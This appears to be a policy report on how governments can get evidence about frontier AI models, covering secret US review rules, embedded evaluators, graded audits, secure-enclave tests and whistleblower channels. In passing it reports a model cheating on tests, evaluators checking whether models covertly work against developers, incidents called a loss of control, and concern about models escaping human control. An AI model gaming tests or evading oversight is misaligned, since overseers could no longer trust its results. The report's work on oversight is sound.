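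Companies that have read the framework also know when to submit a model and how long to allow, while competitors that weren't at the meetings have to guess. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework. They argued that secrecy entrenches the largest developers. Secrecy probably matters less for small developers, few of which can build a model near the frontier, than for small security companies. Those companies could lose customers to a rival with early access and never learn why the rival was chosen.

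Secrecy also leaves room for political favours. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) points out that the administration has already retaliated against an AI company for refusing to drop limits on how customers use its technology. There is no public evidence that officials have used the framework to reward or punish anyone. But a company that suspected favouritism would have no published criteria to check its treatment against, and officials who had acted fairly would find that hard to prove.

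This is worse when one office has several roles. Cairncross's office receives the proposed partner lists, asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, and answers requests for the records. If the October report is right, its head now also oversees some of the testers. An official in that position can delay a model, choose who gets it first, and decide whether anyone outside sees the evidence. Even if national security justifies each secret, it doesn't explain why one office should hold so many.

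### What Britain publishes

The UK AI Security Institute works with intelligence agencies too, but it publishes much more. Its report on GPT-6 Astra gave success rates, comparisons with older models and reasons the result might not carry over to real use. The institute has also described its own errors, for example after the July test.

An adversary may learn something from these reports, such as which model is best at attacking a network, but the institute evidently thinks defenders gain more from them. Publication hasn't stopped developers from cooperating, since OpenAI gave the institute GPT-6.2 Astra after the institute published unflattering results on GPT-6 Astra. That weakens the argument that companies will share models only with a government that keeps its results secret.

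Britain has fewer rules to keep secret, however. It has no legal threshold at which a model needs review and no official list of partners who may get a model early, so we can infer little from the institute's openness about how British ministers would treat such rules. The European Union publishes its threshold in the AI Act, but the Commission keeps companies' answers to its questions confidential. Britain and the EU have published different parts of the system, and the United States currently withholds both.

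## Which arrangements would give governments better evidence?

Governments could learn much more about frontier models without anyone publishing secrets. Five proposals would help: outside evaluators working inside companies, graded audits, tests that hide each side's secrets from the other, confidential filings in a fixed format, and protected channels for employees. Most are better at uncovering what a developer already knows than at producing new evidence.

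### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same.

The evaluators and the company agree on what the evaluation will cover and what the evaluators may see. The evaluators then work at the company, where they run tests, read records and question researchers. They write a report, the company asks for redactions, and the evaluators publish the rest. Officials read the same version as the public unless someone arranges for them to see more of the report.

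Anthropic has gone further in carrying out its pledge. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started work. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's risk staff, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic cannot block their reports, but can ask them to remove certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of a model's design. Other evaluators have less favourable terms. SecureBio, for example, needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

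OpenAI announced agreements with four groups on 16 November. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from Transluce, says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes "scoped rules of access". *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms and concludes that the programme is welcome but falls short of Altman's pledge.

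| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it will examine | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the monitoring of models | The work is narrower than METR had proposed |
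| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and cheating | It cannot publish results about models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | It reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce will be able to use at least one internal model, but its full findings will go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and not to any government official. This limit matters most to governments because outsiders know least about internal models.

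Critics mostly object to the terms rather than the idea. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet, and that evaluators can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list. The companies also fear that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that the companies have discussed having employees watch evaluators at work, which could discourage staff from speaking frankly.

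An earlier METR study shows what deep access can produce. METR investigated for 11 weeks before estimating that the pace of Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

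Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that revealing the causes of the speedup would help other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This is a good reason not to publish the evidence, but it doesn't justify withholding it from a government that can protect it. METR said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so officials who saw it might reach a different conclusion.

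Access also exposed a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it wrote privately. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

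In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. Anthropic gave METR more access afterwards, so an evaluator does not always lose its role after criticising a developer.

Fear of losing access still affects how evaluators write their reports. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack, they worried that a harsh report might stop developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents. They disclosed that this worry had influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stood by their findings.

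They were also short of time. OpenAI first gave them two days on site, then extended the work to six, and a more complete set of transcripts arrived only on the last visit. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than human researchers. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.)

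Evaluators need good security too, because they are another target for thieves. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its access keys to public models in March and probed its systems in May. It believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but called both incidents near-misses.

Embedded evaluators mainly address a developer's failure to disclose what it knows. They can also run some of the missing tests, if they have the time and the company allows it. None of the agreements specifies what result would be bad enough to stop a release.

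### Audits with a stated level of assurance

An embedded evaluator can look for problems nobody has thought of, while an auditor usually starts with a specific claim and checks whether the evidence supports it. Readers of an audit need to know how thoroughly the auditor checked.

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels for audits, AAL-1 to AAL-4. An AAL-1 audit examines particular systems for a limited time and relies considerably on what the company provides. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information and examine the company as a whole. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are meant to detect deception by the company, and AAL-4 requires continuous checking. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

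Suppose a company claims that no employee acting alone can copy its model weights. At a low level of assurance, an auditor might read the security policy, interview the head of security and inspect records the company selected. At a higher level, the auditor would collect the access records independently and search for copies of the weights that the company had not disclosed. Both audits might find the claim true, but the second would be much stronger evidence. An official could accept the weaker audit for a minor model and require the stronger one for a model that foreign spies want.

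The assurance level shows how far the official can trust a result, but not whether the result is acceptable.

AI researcher Ajeya Cotra doubts that the field is ready for much auditing. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she points out that companies do not make standardised claims that auditors can confirm or refute, and that there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Her objection is strongest for claims about how a model will behave, but auditors can already check who has access to a file or whether a company followed its own release procedure.

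The White House accord makes outside review a political commitment, not a legal one. The six companies that signed it in September promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). But Reuters notes that the one-page accord does not explain how auditors should conduct reviews. A company could therefore cite either a short review of one system or a year-long investigation of everything it does as meeting the commitment. OpenAI already counts its November programme towards its commitment, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

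The accord also lets companies choose their own auditors. Anthropic's first choice was the consulting company Accenture, which it will pay directly. The two already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Evaluators objected to such ties in an open letter that more than 200 researchers have signed. They want embedded evaluators to have no other significant business with the companies they assess, to control their own findings and to have protection from retaliation.

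Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess, but a consultant without shares can still have a lot to lose. Transluce avoids one source of pressure by taking no fee from OpenAI. It still depends on OpenAI for access, computing power and permission to see anything beyond the agreed material.

A government could choose the auditors itself. The Federation of American Scientists recommends using federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. These centres have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers, so they could also check the NSA's classified tests for mistakes. But because they depend on the government, they might hesitate to criticise an agency that sends them work. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that with only about five frontier developers, government assessments could be faster and more independent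 than those of a new private industry. The government would have to hire far more testers than CAISI has now.

Audits would mostly help when a developer has evidence but does not share it. They could also reveal that a developer never ran a test it needed. Illinois will legally require annual audits from 2028, which would test how well they work.

### What bank examiners saw at Silicon Valley Bank

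Anthropic has compared METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators place permanently in the largest banks. In the United States, bank examiners have a legal right to see confidential accounts, internal models and board papers. They rate the bank, list problems it must fix, and can escalate to formal orders if it does not. The ratings and most of the findings stay secret, partly because news of a problem could start a run on the bank.

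Examiners had this access at Silicon Valley Bank, and the bank still failed on 10 March 2023, a day after customers withdrew more than $40 billion. In its own review, the Federal Reserve found that the bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average at similar banks. Examiners had warned in 2021 about the bank's preparations for sudden withdrawals. In 2022, the bank changed the assumptions in one of its models, which made its interest rate risk look smaller. Supervisors were still preparing formal action when the bank collapsed. The Federal Reserve concluded that supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was and had not done enough about the problems they found.

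Access is little use if nobody has to act on the findings by a set date. Secrecy made the delay easier, because depositors could not ask why the bank had so many unresolved warnings. An AI regulator could reduce such delays by giving a developer a fixed time to repair a serious fault and telling Congress, in confidence, once the deadline passes.

Bank examiners also have legal powers, agreed measures such as capital ratios, and decades of experience, all of which METR lacks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get whole teams of examiners with rotating staff. He thinks six people cannot audit a frontier developer and would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents.

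### Tests in which both sides keep their secrets

A government may have test questions that it cannot show a developer, while the developer has weights that it does not want to give the government. At the moment, one usually has to trust the other. A *secure enclave* offers an alternative. This is a protected part of a computer whose contents are encrypted so that even the machine's owner should not be able to read them. A test could work like this:

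1. Both sides inspect the testing program and agree on which results it may release.
2. The computer chip produces a signed statement that the agreed program, and no other, is running in the enclave.
3. Each side checks the statement. The developer then sends its encrypted model, the government sends its encrypted questions, and both supply the keys to the enclave.
4. The model answers the questions inside the enclave, and the program marks the answers.
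5. The program releases the agreed results and deletes everything else.

The program can also calculate a fingerprint of the weights, a short code that would change if anyone altered them. Officials could later ask for the released version's fingerprint to check that it is the model they tested.

CAISI is working on secure evaluation with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for studying data without seeing it. OpenMined had already tried the approach with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, using public biology questions and GPT-2, a small model from 2019 that anyone can download. The trial showed that the steps could work together, but not that they would work for a secret model thousands of times larger.

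CSET, which supports this kind of technology, is too optimistic about the hardware when it says that outsiders can now examine AI systems without compromising security or intellectual property. In October 2025, academic researchers described TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secrets from Intel and AMD enclaves. The attacker needs physical access to the machine, which whoever hosts the test will have. The two sides could use a neutral site, but they would then have to trust whoever guards it.

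A more basic problem is deciding what may leave the enclave. If the program releases only a right or wrong mark for each of 1,000 questions, the results contain at most 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, far too little to smuggle out a useful part of the weights. But testers who see only marks can't tell whether the model misunderstood a question, refused to answer or exploited a mistake in the test. METR examined what GPT-5.6 Sol did and found that it was cheating. Testers would learn more if they could take out every full answer, but anyone who obtained those answers could use them to train a rival model.

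Enclaves therefore suit fixed question sets with clear answers better than red-teaming, in which testers need to read each reply before choosing the next attack. A long test of an agent would be even harder to run in an enclave, which would also have to contain the agent's tools and a simulated network.

This technique could help when a developer withholds facts or when one agency will not show its tests to another. It could also make some measurements possible for the first time, such as how well an unreleased model answers classified questions. People would still have to write good questions and decide what score is dangerous.

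### Confidential filings and public counts

Developers describe their tests so differently that officials struggle to compare them. A standard form would help. Each company would submit it when its staff first use a new model, again before release, and at regular intervals afterwards. Officials would read the full version, send relevant parts to other agencies, and publish totals that reveal no secrets.

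OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists much of what such a form would need: the system tested, its tools, how testers tried to get its best performance, the resources they had and how they checked the results. A government would also want to know when the company first used the system internally and what result would have changed the company's decision.

Under De Mooy's proposal, the government would also have to report each year how many models officials reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. Each review would end in one of five ways: release, release with conditions, limited release, a fixed delay to gather evidence, or a restriction under a named law. If officials failed to report, they would have to notify Congress or an inspector general. After repeated failures, the scheme could expire unless Congress renewed it.

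Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the US government reported completing 14 reviews in a year, with a median length of 21 days. Ten ended in unconditional release, three in release with conditions and one in a restriction. A foreign spy would learn very little from these figures. Congress would learn that reviews usually finished within the 30 days in Order 14409, and could ask for a confidential explanation of the restriction. With so few developers, people might guess which company was restricted, but its customers would probably notice anyway.

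CSET suggests that CAISI or the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, could receive sensitive information and pass it on, for example by telling the Department of Homeland Security about a new hacking ability. Of the proposals, this one most directly addresses agencies' failure to share information, provided that someone is required to send the warning by a deadline.

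A fixed form can still produce vague answers. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has been testing a new version of the voluntary reports that grew out of the G7's Hiroshima AI process. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, one organisation said it uses "a combination" of quantitative and qualitative risk metrics, such as how often it flags outputs, but its answer gave no figures. A form that asked for the percentage of outputs flagged and the number checked by hand would be harder to answer vaguely.

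The form would also have to define an incident. In a lawsuit reported by ITPro in November, California's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control at OpenAI. Regular filings could have given officials a running total, but only if they and the company agreed on what counted as an incident.

Developers' usual objections about trade secrets and leaks apply here. In Washington, the government may be the larger obstacle, since the administration has refused to publish even the rules for its reviews.

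### Protected channels for employees

Employees may know about a problem that reporting forms and audits would miss. Under CSET's proposal, they could report it through a secure line to CAISI or the Bureau of Industry and Security. They could report a company for breaking its own safety promises or threatening national security, even if it had broken no law. Officials would check the report and ask the company for evidence without naming the source. The law would forbid retaliation, and the employee might receive compensation for a damaged career.

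Recent dismissals at OpenAI show why staff might want this protection. In October the company fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. The public evidence does not show who is right, but Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

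Embedded evaluators can't substitute for a confidential channel. NPR reports that if an OpenAI employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who wanted to complain about a manager would have to go elsewhere.

Some protected channels for reporting already exist. In November 2025, the European Commission opened an online tool for anonymously reporting breaches of the AI Act to the AI Office. California's SB 53 protects employees with safety responsibilities who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, would add federal protection.

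Existing federal law protects people who reveal a trade secret to the government in confidence, but only if they do so to report a suspected violation of the law. An employee who revealed that a company had ignored its own voluntary safety policy might not be protected.

Rewards for informants are also harder to arrange in AI than in finance. The US Securities and Exchange Commission can pay informants 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases. If a company breaks a voluntary promise about AI, there may be no fine to fund a reward, so Congress would have to provide the money separately.

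Companies can reasonably worry that employees will misunderstand what they have seen or use a complaint to leak secrets. A channel that goes only to trained officials reduces both risks. Employees also worry about whether the officials are independent. Because CAISI's staff now report informally to the White House, an employee with a complaint about a company close to the administration might prefer an inspector general or a congressional committee.

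### Which gaps would remain?

The invented defence ministry wanted to know how an agent behaves after a week alone, but nobody had tested it for more than six hours. An embedded evaluator could discover that the longer test was missing, and the company could then run it and count, say, 12 serious mistakes. The ministry would still have no rule for deciding whether 12 was too many.

| Proposal | The developer knows but does not disclose | One agency knows but does not tell another | Nobody has measured it | There is no standard to judge it |
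|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Yes, within the agreed access | No | Partly, if they can run new tests | No |
| Graded audits | Yes, for the claims they cover | Only if agencies share the audits | Partly: they can show that a test is missing | No: they grade the evidence, not the risk |
| Tests that protect both sides' secrets | Partly, for questions a program can mark | Partly: one agency can use another's test without seeing it | Partly, if someone has written the test | No |
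| Filings in a fixed format | Yes, for the questions on the form | Yes, if someone must pass them on | No, though blank answers show what is missing | No |
| Protected channels for employees | Yes, if someone comes forward | Only if the agency that receives a report passes it on | No, though staff can reveal that nobody ran a test | No |
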